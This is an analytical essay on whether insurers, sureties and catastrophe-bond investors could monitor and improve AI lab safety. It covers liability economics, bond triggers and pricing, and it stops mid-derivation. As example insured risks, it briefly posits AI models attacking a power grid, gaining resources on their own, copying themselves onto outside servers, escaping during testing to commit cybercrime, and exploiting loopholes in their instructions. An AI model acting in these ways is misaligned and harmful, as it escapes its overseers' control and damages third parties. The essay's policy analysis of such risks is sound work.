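# Insurers, Sureties and Bond Investors as Monitors of AI Lab Safety

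## How bonds, insurance and sureties put outsiders' money at risk

Insurers, sureties and bond investors are paid to take on part of the cost of other people's misfortunes or mistakes. Businesses and governments have long used them to cover hurricanes, building contracts and industrial accidents. Some researchers now want to use them for AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for compulsory insurance on the model of nuclear power, while AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. A related idea is to make labs post surety bonds. A lab's safety practices are hard to see from outside, and few outsiders lose money when those practices are poor. Proponents hope that people with money at stake would examine the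 practices more closely and press the lab to fix any weaknesses they found.

### Why liability may not be enough

A firm that may have to pay damages for harming others has a reason to be careful. That reason weakens when the harm could exceed everything the firm owns. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they have only $30,000 to lose.

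Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm with assets y instead minimises x + p(x)·min(y, h), because it can never pay out more than y. If y is smaller than h, the firm spends too little on care. It may also take up activities it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility has only a hundred million dollars to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

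Suppose an AI lab has $100 million of assets, and each year there is a 2% chance that one of its models carries out a cyberattack that damages a power grid and costs other people $300 million. A precaution that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance. It would save $3 million a year in expected damage (1% of $300 million), so it is worth having. But it would save the lab only $1 million (1% of the $100 million it has to lose), so a lab that considers only its own money will not pay for it. The largest labs could afford a $300 million accident, and only in far larger accidents would their own losses be smaller than the total damage. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level of liability beyond which more exposure would probably not make a developer more careful.

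The severity of the problem also depends on the legal rule. A firm pays whenever it causes harm under strict liability, but only if it took less than due care under negligence. Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability. That advantage depends on courts being able to tell what due care is, which is far from settled for the most advanced AI.

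A lab can skip a safety test for years without an accident, and the people it endangers have no way of knowing. Trout points out that courts act only after the harm, through slow and costly litigation. Some injurers never reach court, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call the disappearing defendant problem. Trout adds that the labs that get ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Such labs might respond to a premium due this year even though they will give little weight to a possible lawsuit.

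Few judgment-proof firms would buy cover voluntarily. A fair premium for the imagined lab, equal to the insurer's expected payout, would be $6 million a year, and two-thirds of that would pay for damage that victims would otherwise bear. This is one reason Trout wants insurance to be compulsory. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover as a condition of a licence.

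Requiring insurance can also create moral hazard, meaning that a firm has less reason to prevent a loss once someone else bears it. If the lab must buy full cover and the insurer can see whether it has adopted the $2 million precaution, adopting it cuts the fair premium from $6 million to $3 million, so the lab does. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium stays the same and the lab saves nothing by being careful. In Shavell's model, firms that must insure fully with insurers who cannot observe them take no care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that in such conditions it may be better to require firms to own a minimum amount of assets instead. The case for insurance as a safety measure therefore depends heavily on how much the insurer can find out about a firm's precautions.

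### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond is a security whose holders lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster happens. The first ones appeared in the mid-1990s, after Hurricane Andrew left insurers on the US coast short of reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy). By the end of June 2026 the market had grown to $65.6 billion, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

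*Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) describes how these bonds usually work. The sponsor, the party that wants protection, sets up a special-purpose company, which sells the bond to investors and puts their money in a trust account, in safe assets such as US Treasury bills. The investors receive the interest on those assets plus a coupon that the sponsor pays them for bearing the risk. If a disaster meets the bond's trigger, the principal goes to the sponsor. If the bond expires first, after three years on average, the investors get their principal back. Because the money is in the account from the start, the sponsor doesn't have to worry about whether anyone will be able to pay.

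Suppose the imagined lab sponsors a bond of $300 million. AI Frontiers guesses that investors in an AI bond would expect to lose 2% of their principal in an average year and would demand 10% to 14% a year in return. The lab would pay them $30 million to $42 million a year, at least five times the expected loss. After the accident, the $300 million goes to the lab, which can pay its victims in full, though the contract would have to ensure that it did. The investors lose their principal but keep any coupons they have already received, which are the lab's only loss.

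All this assumes that the accident meets the trigger, and triggers come in three main types. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses, which for a lab would be the damages it had to pay. The payout follows the real loss closely, but investors may wait years for a court to settle the amount. This type also carries the most moral hazard. Braun and Kousky warn that an insurer that sponsors such a bond may become laxer in choosing customers and handling claims, and that investors cannot see its business well enough to tell. Investors have still accepted indemnity triggers, which accounted for 67.5% of new bonds by value in 2022 and almost 78% so far in 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026).

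A parametric trigger depends on a measured event. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, an outside firm checked the storm's central pressure and path against the terms of the island's bond, and on November 7 the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive the full $150 million. Air pressure leaves little room for dispute, but a suitable measure for AI is harder to identify. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI that gains access, on its own, to resources above some threshold. A model could do $300 million of damage without crossing that threshold, in which case the investors would lose nothing and the lab would have $100 million to compensate its victims. The bond would also pay if a model crossed the threshold but did no harm. The risk of either mismatch is called basis risk.

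A bond with an index trigger pays out when losses across a whole industry pass a set figure. If that figure were $1 billion of losses from AI, the $300 million accident alone would not trigger a payout. For hurricanes, an index has the advantage that a single insurer can do little to change it. That advantage would be smaller for AI, because there are only a handful of leading labs and one lab's accident might make up most of the total. According to AI Frontiers, an index also spreads the cost of one developer's failure over all developers, which may weaken each one's reason to be careful. In the second quarter of 2026, industry indices accounted for 15% of new catastrophe bonds and parametric triggers for about 3%.

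Most holders of such bonds would be specialists. Jamaica's $200 million replacement bond had 25 investors, and funds that deal in insurance risk made up 69% of them, according to the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond*.

### Liability insurance

Under an insurance policy, the lab pays a premium and an insurer promises to pay claims against the lab up to a limit. The money isn't set aside in advance, so victims depend on the insurer's own finances. The insurer passes part of the risk to reinsurers, but how much it would pass on for an AI lab is unknown. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* puts reinsurers' long-run share of catastrophe losses at about 20%. If the same share applied here, the insurer would lose $240 million in the accident and the reinsurers $60 million. The lab would have lost its premium and would probably pay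 more for its next policy.

An insurer that pays a claim cannot recover the money from the lab, because it has no right to its customer's assets (Greer, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Surety*, a 2017 presentation for actuaries). It has to protect itself beforehand by inspecting the customer, setting conditions or charging more for worse risks. Trout accepts that these tools reduce moral hazard without ending it.

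If the policy's limit were only $50 million, the lab would owe the other $250 million but could pay only $100 million of it, leaving its victims $150 million short. Insurers may set low limits because they have no long record of AI losses from which to set a price, and AI Frontiers notes that an AI catastrophe could exceed the capital of any single insurer.

### Surety bonds

A surety bond is a guarantee, not an investment. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* lists its three parties: the principal, who owes some duty; the obligee, whom the bond protects; and the surety, usually an insurance company, which answers for the principal if it fails. The principal here is a firm, not a sum of money as in a catastrophe bond. For example, a lab might have to give a government agency a bond guaranteeing that the lab will pay for any damage up to $300 million.

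If a lab does not pay what it owes after an accident, the surety pays and then seeks repayment from the lab. In *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, a chapter in a manual for surety lawyers, Shahinian and Kantar stress that "the surety never indemnifies its principal" (here, the lab). Before it issues a bond, the surety has the firm sign an agreement to repay every loss, provide collateral once claims arrive and let the surety inspect its books. In a closely held company, the owners usually have to sign as well, often with their spouses.

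So the lab loses its $100 million after all, and the surety loses $200 million, or more if other creditors get a share in the bankruptcy. A lab with $1 billion would have repaid the whole $300 million, and the surety would have lost nothing. Sureties therefore choose customers much as a bank chooses borrowers, and aim for no losses at all, though they still have some. Greer and colleagues put losses and claims expenses at 40% of US surety premiums between 1995 and 2016, against 72% for a broad class of liability insurance. In the first nine months of 2025, losses were 12.2% and 12.8% of premiums at the two largest sureties, but 43.3% at the fourth largest, according to the Surety & Fidelity Association of America's *Quarterly Countrywide Surety Top 100 Writers* (2025).

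A surety bond preserves a lab's incentive to take care because the lab's own money stays at risk. But the surety is concerned with safety only to the extent that an accident might leave the lab unable to repay it. If the lab is very rich, the surety has more reason to examine its accounts than its safety tests.

The table shows who bears how much of the $300 million loss in each case. It assumes the lab still has $100 million after paying for its cover, and leaves out coupons, premiums, fees and legal costs.

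| Arrangement | Lab loses | Outsiders lose | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | $100 million | Nothing | $200 million |
| Catastrophe bond that pays in full | Nothing | Investors: $300 million | Nothing |
| Catastrophe bond that does not pay | $100 million | Nothing | $200 million |
| Liability insurance for the full amount | Nothing | Insurer: $240 million; reinsurers: $60 million | Nothing |
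| Surety bond for the full amount | $100 million | Surety: $200 million | Nothing |

### Incentive, access and influence

Moving a loss from victims to investors helps the victims but does not by itself prevent the accident. To help prevent it, whoever holds the risk must first have an incentive to inspect the lab, meaning that they gain more from inspecting than it costs. A large stake does not guarantee this, because an investor can instead demand a higher coupon, or hold a small piece of many bonds and leave the scrutiny to others.

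Outsiders with money at risk also need access to information about how dangerous a lab's models are. A surety's right to inspect the books would reveal a lab's debts, but probably not whether its newest model can break into a power company's computers. Bond investors usually start from a specialist firm's estimate of the risk. For storms, that estimate draws on scientific models and data about the insured property, but nothing as well tested exists for AI.

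The last requirement is influence, which means the lab must do something differently because of what the holder found. The holder can raise the price, write conditions into the contract or refuse to deal. A coupon fixed for three years gives investors little influence over the lab until it wants to sell another bond, so a proposal in AI Frontiers would add a surcharge that changes with an independent rating of the lab's safety. Refusal works only on a lab that needs the cover, and a lab can go without it if no law requires it.

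Shareholders also have money at stake in a lab and may know it better than any insurer, but they profit when a risk succeeds. Suppose the imagined lab, uninsured, could earn an extra $2 million by releasing a model early, but doing so would raise the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 3%. Its shareholders would gain $2 million and add $1 million to their expected losses, so they would favour the release, even though the expected damage to everyone would rise by $3 million. An insurer that had covered the lab in full for a fixed premium would bear that whole $3 million and receive none of the profit. It would have the same reason to object even if the early release earned $50 million and was well worth the risk.

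## Theory: when a financial stake makes an outsider inspect

An insurer or investor has a financial reason to inspect a lab only if inspecting saves it more than it costs. Let L be the loss that the cover pays for, s the share of that loss that one holder bears, d the fall in the yearly probability of the loss that the holder's inspection brings about, and k the yearly cost of inspecting. The holder gains from inspecting if

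s × L × d > k.

A single insurer covering the imagined lab's $300 million accident in full would save $3 million a year (1% of $300 million) if its inspection led the lab to adopt the $2 million precaution. The $500,000 inspection would be well worth paying for.

But suppose the insurer has only a 50% chance of discovering the missing precaution and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting the lab to adopt it. The expected saving is then $750,000. If the lab's chance of agreeing is only 20%, the expected saving falls to $300,000 and the insurer will not inspect. Access raises the chance of discovery and influence raises the chance of agreement, so a lack of either can remove the incentive to inspect.

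### Free-riding and delegated monitoring

Now suppose 25 investors, as many as bought Jamaica's latest bond, hold $12 million each. Even if an inspection were certain to succeed, an investor who paid $500,000 for it would save only $120,000. So nobody inspects, although an inspection would save the group $3 million. Each investor would prefer to free-ride, letting someone else pay.

The same problem arises in lending. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) gives a simple version of a model Diamond published in 1984. A firm needs $1 million, and 10,000 people have $100 each to lend. The firm's project will be worth $1.4 million with 80% probability and $1 million otherwise, but only the firm sees which. Checking costs $200, twice what each lender has at stake, so no lender checks. They can only threaten to shut the firm down if it pays less than it promised, and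 Diamond assumes a shutdown leaves nothing for anyone. The firm then pays only 80% of the time, so lenders who need an expected return of 5% must charge 31.25% (0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05).

The lenders could instead deposit their money in a bank that checks on behalf of them all. Let K be the cost of one check, m the number of lenders, S the saving from avoiding needless shutdowns, and D the extra cost of relying on someone else. Delegation pays when

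K + D ≤ min[S, m × K].

In the example K is $200, S is $200,000 and m × K is $2 million. The cost D arises because the depositors cannot see whether the bank has checked. In Diamond's solution, they shut the bank down if it fails to repay them in full, and the banker keeps whatever is left after repaying them. This does not work for a bank with a single loan, which fails whenever its borrower does badly. A bank with two unrelated loans can survive one bad result, so it fails only 4% of the time. Its banker will check both borrowers as long as they pay at least 18.875%, because checking leaves the banker with more money when one of the two loans goes bad.

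A monitor for AI risk would also need a stake that rewards diligence and several risks that rarely go wrong together. A modelling firm paid a flat fee to assess an AI bond would risk little except its reputation by being careless. Spreading the risk would be difficult with only a handful of leading labs, and Diamond concedes that even ordinary borrowers' defaults tend to coincide. The comparison is limited because Diamond's banker learns how a project turned out, which makes bad results less wasteful but not less frequent. A lab's insurer would have to prevent the accident, which would require influence as well as information.

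Splitting a risk among a few large holders may do less damage to monitoring. In the *Multiple-bank lending* model, banks that share loans free-ride on and duplicate one another's monitoring, but each can also spread its money over more firms, which encourages monitoring. Either effect can be larger, so theory alone does not settle whether insurers that jointly covered every lab would inspect more or less than insurers that each covered one.

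### Charging more instead of inspecting

Diamond's small lenders respond to their ignorance by charging a high rate. Investors in an AI bond could do the same. If they were unsure whether the yearly chance of an accident was 2% or 3%, they could demand a coupon high enough for 3% without investigating further. The lab would pay more for its cover but get no reward for becoming safer.

A high premium does not always protect an insurer, because it can drive away the safest customers. Suppose half of all labs have a 1% chance of the $300 million accident, half have a 3% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. The fair premiums are $3 million and $9 million, and the average is $6 million. At that price the safer labs would overpay by $3 million and may go without cover, leaving the insurer with the dangerous labs and an expected loss of $3 million on each. This problem, which economists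 call adverse selection, gives the insurer a reason to find out which labs are safer and safe labs a reason to welcome an inspector.

Inspection of this sort may still not prevent accidents. An insurer that turned away a dangerous lab, or an investor who sold the bond after a worrying discovery, would protect its own money but leave the lab as dangerous as before. The lab becomes safer only if it changes its behaviour to get cover or a better price. A holder has a more direct interest in prevention once its price is fixed for the term, because every accident it prevents saves it money. It may lose that benefit at renewal, when a safer lab can ask for a discount or take its business elsewhere.

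### Harm beyond the cap

A holder can lose no more than its principal or its policy limit. If C is that cap and h is the harm, the holder loses min(C, h), the same expression that describes a judgment-proof firm's loss in Shavell's model. Suppose the lab's models could also cause a second kind of accident, as likely as the attack on the power grid but causing $30 billion in damage. The holders of a $300 million bond would save the same amount by preventing either one. If the smaller accident were slightly easier to prevent, they would work on preventing that one, even though the larger one would do a hundred times as much harm.

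In the extreme case of human extinction, investors would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bond, so buying it gives them no extra reason to prevent extinction. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such risks commercially uninsurable and estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the paper.

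Trout replies that some causes of extinction may also cause smaller catastrophes, so insurers that worked to prevent the smaller ones would reduce both risks. For example, a safeguard that stops a model from copying itself onto outside servers could plausibly help against both. But Trout does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building safe AI that are irrelevant to their customers' existing products, and some researchers think the most dangerous future systems will require such methods.

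### Triggers and private information

A catastrophe bond's trigger affects how much investors need to know about the sponsor. Finken and Laux (2009), in *Catastrophe Bonds and Reinsurance*, argue that parametric and index triggers have an advantage because investors can price the bonds without knowing the sponsor's private risk. Brandts and Laux (2005) make the same argument and show how it works in a working paper, *ART versus reinsurance*.

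In one model, an insurer's current reinsurer has learned whether the insurer is high-risk or low-risk, but rival reinsurers have not. A rival that offers an average price will attract mostly high-risk insurers, because the current reinsurer will match the offer for its low-risk customers and let the others go. Rivals therefore bid cautiously, and the current reinsurer can overcharge a low-risk insurer.

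Suppose a catastrophe strikes in 10% of years, and when it does, a low-risk insurer has a 30% chance of losing $100 million and a high-risk insurer a 60% chance. The fair premiums are $3 million and $6 million. If half of all insurers are of each type, the model implies that a low-risk insurer will pay about $5 million on average.

A parametric bond gives this insurer an alternative to reinsurance. The chance that a storm reaches a given strength is the same whoever sponsors the bond, so investors can offer a fair price without investigating the insurer. The insurer still faces basis risk. If the trigger misses a third of its losses, the insurer will have an uncovered loss in 1% of years. If each uncovered loss does a further $50 million of damage to its finances, basis risk costs it $500,000 a year. The insurer will therefore pay a reinsurer up to $3.5 million before it prefers the bond.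 The reinsurer lowers its price to that level, and the insurer never has to issue the bond.

The bond also makes the reinsurer less willing to investigate. The reinsurer will pay to learn a customer's risk only if it expects to earn more from the information than the investigation costs. In this example, it expects to earn $750,000 per customer without the bond and $250,000 with it, so a $500,000 investigation is worthwhile only if the bond is unavailable. Brandts and Laux consider an investigation that sorts good risks from bad, so their result concerns monitoring and does not show that accidents become more common.

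A trigger that the sponsor cannot affect also lets the sponsor keep the benefit of being careful. Suppose the imagined lab's accident usually follows an outside event, such as the discovery of a serious flaw in the software that power companies use. A bond pays the lab $300 million whenever such an event occurs, whether or not its model then does any harm. The lab keeps the money if there is no accident and pays it to the victims if there is one.

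Suppose the bond pays out in 75% of accidents. An accident then costs the lab $300 million in those cases and its own $100 million in the rest, or $250 million on average. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it is worth $2.5 million a year to the lab and costs $2 million. If basis risk were greater and the bond paid out in fewer than half of accidents, the precaution would be worth less than $2 million and the lab would skip it.

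The table compares this bond with two others. It assumes that the price of cover does not change with the lab's behaviour.

| What releases the $300 million | Lab's yearly gain from the precaution | Investors' yearly gain from the precaution | Average shortfall for victims per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own losses (indemnity) | Nothing | $3 million | Nothing |
| An outside event, which coincides with 75% of accidents | $2.5 million | Nothing | $50 million |
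| An event that the lab's own model causes, in 75% of accidents | $250,000 | $2.25 million | $50 million |

With an indemnity trigger, only the investors have a financial reason to want the precaution, so safety depends on whether they inspect. When the trigger is an outside event, the lab has its own reason to take care, and the investors have no reason to inspect. The trigger suggested in AI Frontiers, an AI that gains resources above some threshold, belongs in the last row. It is parametric, but the lab's conduct affects how likely the trigger is to be met, so investors would still need to know the lab's private risk. The advantage that Finken and Laux describe would largely disappear, but the basis risk would remain.

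### The cost of full collateral

A catastrophe bond must hold a dollar in trust for every dollar of cover, while an insurer can promise far more than it holds because its customers rarely all claim at once. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2006), in *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer*, ask why anyone would choose the bond when it ties up more capital. Holding capital is expensive because of taxes, regulation and the risk that managers misuse it. If these costs were the same for bonds and insurers, and insurers could write any contract they liked, bonds would be redundant at best.

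Their answer concerns what happens when an insurer goes bankrupt. Suppose customer A has a 10% chance of losing $100, customer B has a 1% chance, and $150 is available to cover both. If an insurer holds all of it, it pays claims in full unless both customers have a loss, in which case each gets $75. On average, A recovers 99.75 cents per dollar lost but B only 97.5 cents, because B's losses are more likely to coincide with a claim from A than the reverse. Moving $50 into a bond that pays only B raises B's average to 98.3 cents and lowers A's to 99.67.

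Full collateral can therefore be worth having if the insurer might fail, its contracts cannot specify who gets what if it does, and some customers would suffer more than others. Even then it may cost too much, because the money in B's bond cannot cover anyone else's losses in a year when B has none. Bonds become more attractive if they are cheaper to set up and run than an insurance company.

A lab might resemble customer B. It would seldom claim, but a failure of its model could also hurt many of the insurer's other customers, and the insurer might run out of money just when the lab's victims needed to be paid. Collateral would protect those victims and remove the need to check whether the investors can pay, but it would not give the investors any more reason to check on the lab.

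### Trout's test: does cover reduce harm overall?

An insurer that inspects a lab may still not make it safer than it would have been without insurance. Trout says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. Those efforts can include inspections, conditions, risk-based premiums, deductibles and safety research. Trout compares the result with what liability, market pressure and self-interest would achieve without insurance. If these already led firms to take the right amount of care, insurance could not improve on it. How much it could improve depends on what distorts firms' decisions. Trout does not try to measure the loss reduction or the moral hazard, so the framework can be used to judge where insurance is likely to help, but not by how much.

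Judgment-proofness is the best-known distortion, and Trout's 2024 paper treated it as the main one for AI, but the 2025 paper gives it less weight. Trout argues that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a $20 billion liability, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive one by raising more money. Trout also guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is an intuition, but a reasonable one about people who believe they are in a race to decide humanity's future.

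Trout gives more weight to the race between labs. Labs have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy customers, such as invented facts, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins them few sales. A start-up that is running out of money may also fear falling behind more than it fears a lawsuit. An insurer has no stake in which lab wins. But a fair premium would leave each lab with much the same trade-off between safety and speed, so the insurer would have to impose safety conditions or invest in prevention itself. Trout expects this to set a minimum standard of safety, which may still be well below the ideal.

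Some safety work also benefits a lab's competitors, who can copy the research without paying for it and who share the damage to the industry's reputation if something goes wrong. An insurer that covered all the leading labs would capture more of the benefit from safety research than any one lab could. Labs may also take less care if they expect the government to pay for part of a disaster, but Trout is less sure that insurance would change this.

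The remaining distortions are psychological. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, and managers who stay for only a few years have little reason to worry about accidents that may happen after they leave. Insurers have more experience of rare disasters, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. However, they have no more data on AI catastrophes than the labs do, and they know less about the technology. Trout argues that insurers would at least pay attention to the risk.

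Trout concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the lab's customers, and proposes making insurance against them compulsory. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. When the victims are customers, the market already punishes unsafe products to some extent.

Whether insurers would achieve this depends on four things, the first of which is the type of policyholder. Inspecting one large company costs less per dollar of cover than inspecting thousands of households, and the company can supply better information. Insurers would have both advantages with a few large AI labs.

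Whether insurers work to prevent harm depends partly on the type of risk. A liability insurer can reduce its claims by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame, for instance by keeping damaging evidence out of court. Trout thinks that clear and strict liability would make prevention the better investment. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. When a risk is new and modest, insurers often sell small policies and use the claims to learn what to charge. They cannot do that with catastrophes, so they either study the risk in advance or refuse to cover it. Trout finds that they have priced known dangers fairly well but failed to foresee new ones, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. They also struggle when claims arrive decades later, as with asbestos, or when criminals change their methods, and all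 of these difficulties could arise with AI.

Specialist insurers tend to do better than generalists, and mutuals, which belong to the firms they insure, tend to do better than insurers owned by outside investors. Members of a mutual keep the savings from fewer accidents and can put pressure on one another. In an AI mutual, the members would be the labs themselves, which complicates the case for outside scrutiny. Trout would still exclude captives, through which a single lab would insure itself and answer to nobody else.

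The last factor is the structure of the insurance market. An insurer that pays to make a lab safer may lose the lab's business to a competitor that spent nothing on the improvement and can charge a lower premium. This is the same free-riding problem that bondholders face, and an insurer with no competitors avoids it. But if labs are liable only for negligence, such an insurer may have a different reason to hold back. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with its industry's usual practice. An insurer that covered the whole industry would want every lab to meet that standard, but it might resist research that raised the standard, because customers that fell short of it would then be easier to sue.

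## Catastrophe bonds proposed for AI labs

Nobody has yet sold a catastrophe bond for AI risk. In September 2026 Brittany Baker of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, still described AI as a future factor for this market (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*).

The proposals differ over who would sponsor such a bond. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that insurers might use catastrophe bonds to pass the cost of society-wide AI incidents on to investors. Those investors would have a contract with the insurer but not with the lab, so they would have no obvious way to get information from the lab or change what it does. Two more detailed proposals would have the AI developer sponsor the bond, which would give investors some leverage over it.

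### A coupon that depends on safety

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil wrote the proposal that AI Frontiers published in January 2026. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and would presumably gain from a market that needs such measurements. Weil is a law professor who studies liability for AI.

The safety surcharge in Reti and Weil's plan would be added to a base rate and vary with the lab's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a standard rating by independent assessors. They compare the index to a credit rating, because a safer lab would pay less for its cover, just as a sounder borrower pays less for a loan. They do not say how large the surcharge would be or how often the score would change.

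The index does not exist yet. Reti and Weil expect it to draw on organisations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of AI labs, could also contribute. An industry consortium or a standards body would combine the findings into one score. A consortium controlled by the labs would in effect be rating its own members, so it would matter a lot who chose the auditors.

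Labs would also have to publish measures of their technical and operational risks and allow outside audits. Reti and Weil consider this a benefit because investors would otherwise have to guess at a price for the bonds. But a lab that wants to hide its risks might prefer to go without coverage.

Rewarding prevention through a catastrophe bond has one recent precedent. In February 2025 the North Carolina Insurance Underwriting Association sold a $600 million bond that encouraged work to reduce damage before a storm arrives. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) reports that it was the first to do so, after several earlier attempts had failed. A fair score would be harder to produce for AI labs, because assessors are still working out which practices prevent AI accidents, while engineers know a good deal about which roofs survive a hurricane.

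### The price of cover

To arrive at their coupon, Reti and Weil multiply their guess of a 2% expected loss by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 and then add the original 2%:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Investors in catastrophe bonds usually define the multiple as the coupon divided by the expected loss, so a 10% coupon is a multiple of 5 and a 14% coupon is a multiple of 7. The difference matters because Reti and Weil support their figures with historical multiples of roughly 2 to 5, which follow the usual definition. Their range of 4 to 6 would give a coupon of 8% to 12% under that definition.

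The average multiple was 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026, down from 3.14 a year earlier, according to Artemis. It had reached 6.87 in the third quarter of 2023, the highest until then (Artemis, *Elevated multiples and spreads persist in cat bond market*, 2023). The lowest quarterly figure between 2013 and 2023 was 1.65. Both extremes came in third quarters, when few bonds are sold and the averages are less reliable. The table applies each figure to a $300 million bond with an expected loss of 2%.

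| Price | Coupon divided by expected loss | Coupon | Lab's yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market average, third quarter of 2017 | 1.65 | 3.3% | $9.9 million |
| Market average, second quarter of 2026 | 2.29 | 4.6% | $13.7 million |
| Proposed AI bond, low estimate | 5 | 10% | $30 million |
| Market average, third quarter of 2023 | 6.87 | 13.7% | $41.2 million |
| Proposed AI bond, high estimate | 7 | 14% | $42 million |

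The proposed AI bond would cost two to three times what investors now charge for a typical bond with the same expected loss. That is plausible for a risk that nobody can model well, and cyber bond prices may be a closer comparison than storm bond prices. The 2% expected loss is much more doubtful than the multiple, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base it on. If the true figure were 4%, a lab paying 10% would be paying close to the current market multiple.

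To estimate how much cover the industry could afford, Reti and Weil suppose that five labs each pay $10 million a year. They find this plausible because leading labs already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. At an annual price of 10% to 14% of the collateral, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. For comparison, the average catastrophe bond sold in the second quarter of 2026 raised $236 million. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could expand the market for AI catastrophe bonds to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

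It is unclear whether the five labs would share this collateral. If they did, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of an accident that used up all of it, the chance of at least one such accident would be almost 10% a year. With $500 million of collateral, investors would expect to lose $48 million a year and receive $50 million, very little reward for the risk. For a shared pool's expected loss to be 2% a year, each lab's chance of such an accident would have to be about 0.4%. Such an accident at one lab would also leave the other four without cover. Separate bonds would avoid both problems but give each lab only $70 million to $100 million of cover.

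### Who gains when a lab becomes safer

A lab that paid 14% instead of 10% on $100 million of cover would pay an extra $4 million a year. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, which works out to about $4 million every half hour.

A lab might still respond to the surcharge if avoiding it saved more than a precaution cost. The imagined lab would spend $2 million on a safeguard to save $4 million. But it would probably not delay an important model for that saving. If the model brought in just 1% of Anthropic's revenue, each week of delay would mean $13 million in lost sales. The surcharge would need to apply to far more cover to affect such decisions. On $5 billion of cover, the difference between 10% and 14% is $200 million a year.

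A high multiple helps safety in one way, by increasing what a lab saves when it reduces risk. Halving the expected loss on $300 million of cover, from 2% to 1%, saves investors $3 million a year. If the coupon stayed at five times the expected loss, it would fall from 10% to 5% and save the lab $15 million a year. The lab would then have reason to adopt some precautions that cost more than the insured losses they prevent, which could partly make up for the bond not covering harm beyond its cap. The coupon would probably fall by less, though, because bonds with very low expected losses often have higher multiples. In the second quarter of 2026, Artemis recorded multiples above 10 on some bonds with an expected loss below 1%.

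Reti and Weil also claim that the surcharge would make human extinction less likely. Investors have no extra reason to prevent extinction, but an index could still reward precautions against it if the assessors thought them important enough to measure.

Investors would have much less to gain from a safer lab. A fund holding $10 million of the bond expects to lose $200,000 a year, so halving the risk is worth $100,000 to it, less than the $500,000 cost of the inspection.

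The surcharge could even give the fund a reason to oppose the improvement. If the lab halves its risk and its coupon falls from 14% to 10%, the fund's expected loss falls by $100,000 a year, but its income falls by $400,000. A cautious fund might not mind, because its money is safer, but it would be unlikely to pay for the improvement. With a fixed coupon, the fund would at least benefit from the $100,000 reduction in expected loss without losing income.

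A safety-linked coupon therefore strengthens the lab's incentive to be safe but weakens investors' incentive to scrutinize the lab. That scrutiny falls to the assessors who compile the index, and they have no principal at stake. They might do it well out of professional pride or to protect their reputations, but they could have those motives without a bond.

### A model of how investors would set the price

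*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) supports a similar idea with a small economic model. It focuses more on today's AI systems than on extreme disasters, with examples such as a system that exploits loopholes in its instructions or repeatedly states falsehoods where accuracy matters. Each developer would choose its own trigger. Accredited auditors would then rate the developer's risk management and the trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

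In the model, Z is the effect that an AI system has on the world, and harm counts as a negative number. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with its centre at μ and a width that depends on s. If Z turns out to be at or below the trigger τ, they lose all their money. They therefore put the probability of losing it at

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

If the trigger is not met, each dollar in the bond becomes R dollars. An investor could instead put the dollar into a riskless asset and receive r dollars for certain. The investor's satisfaction from having w dollars is 1 − e^(−aw), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. Competition among investors pushes R to the level at which the two choices are equally attractive:

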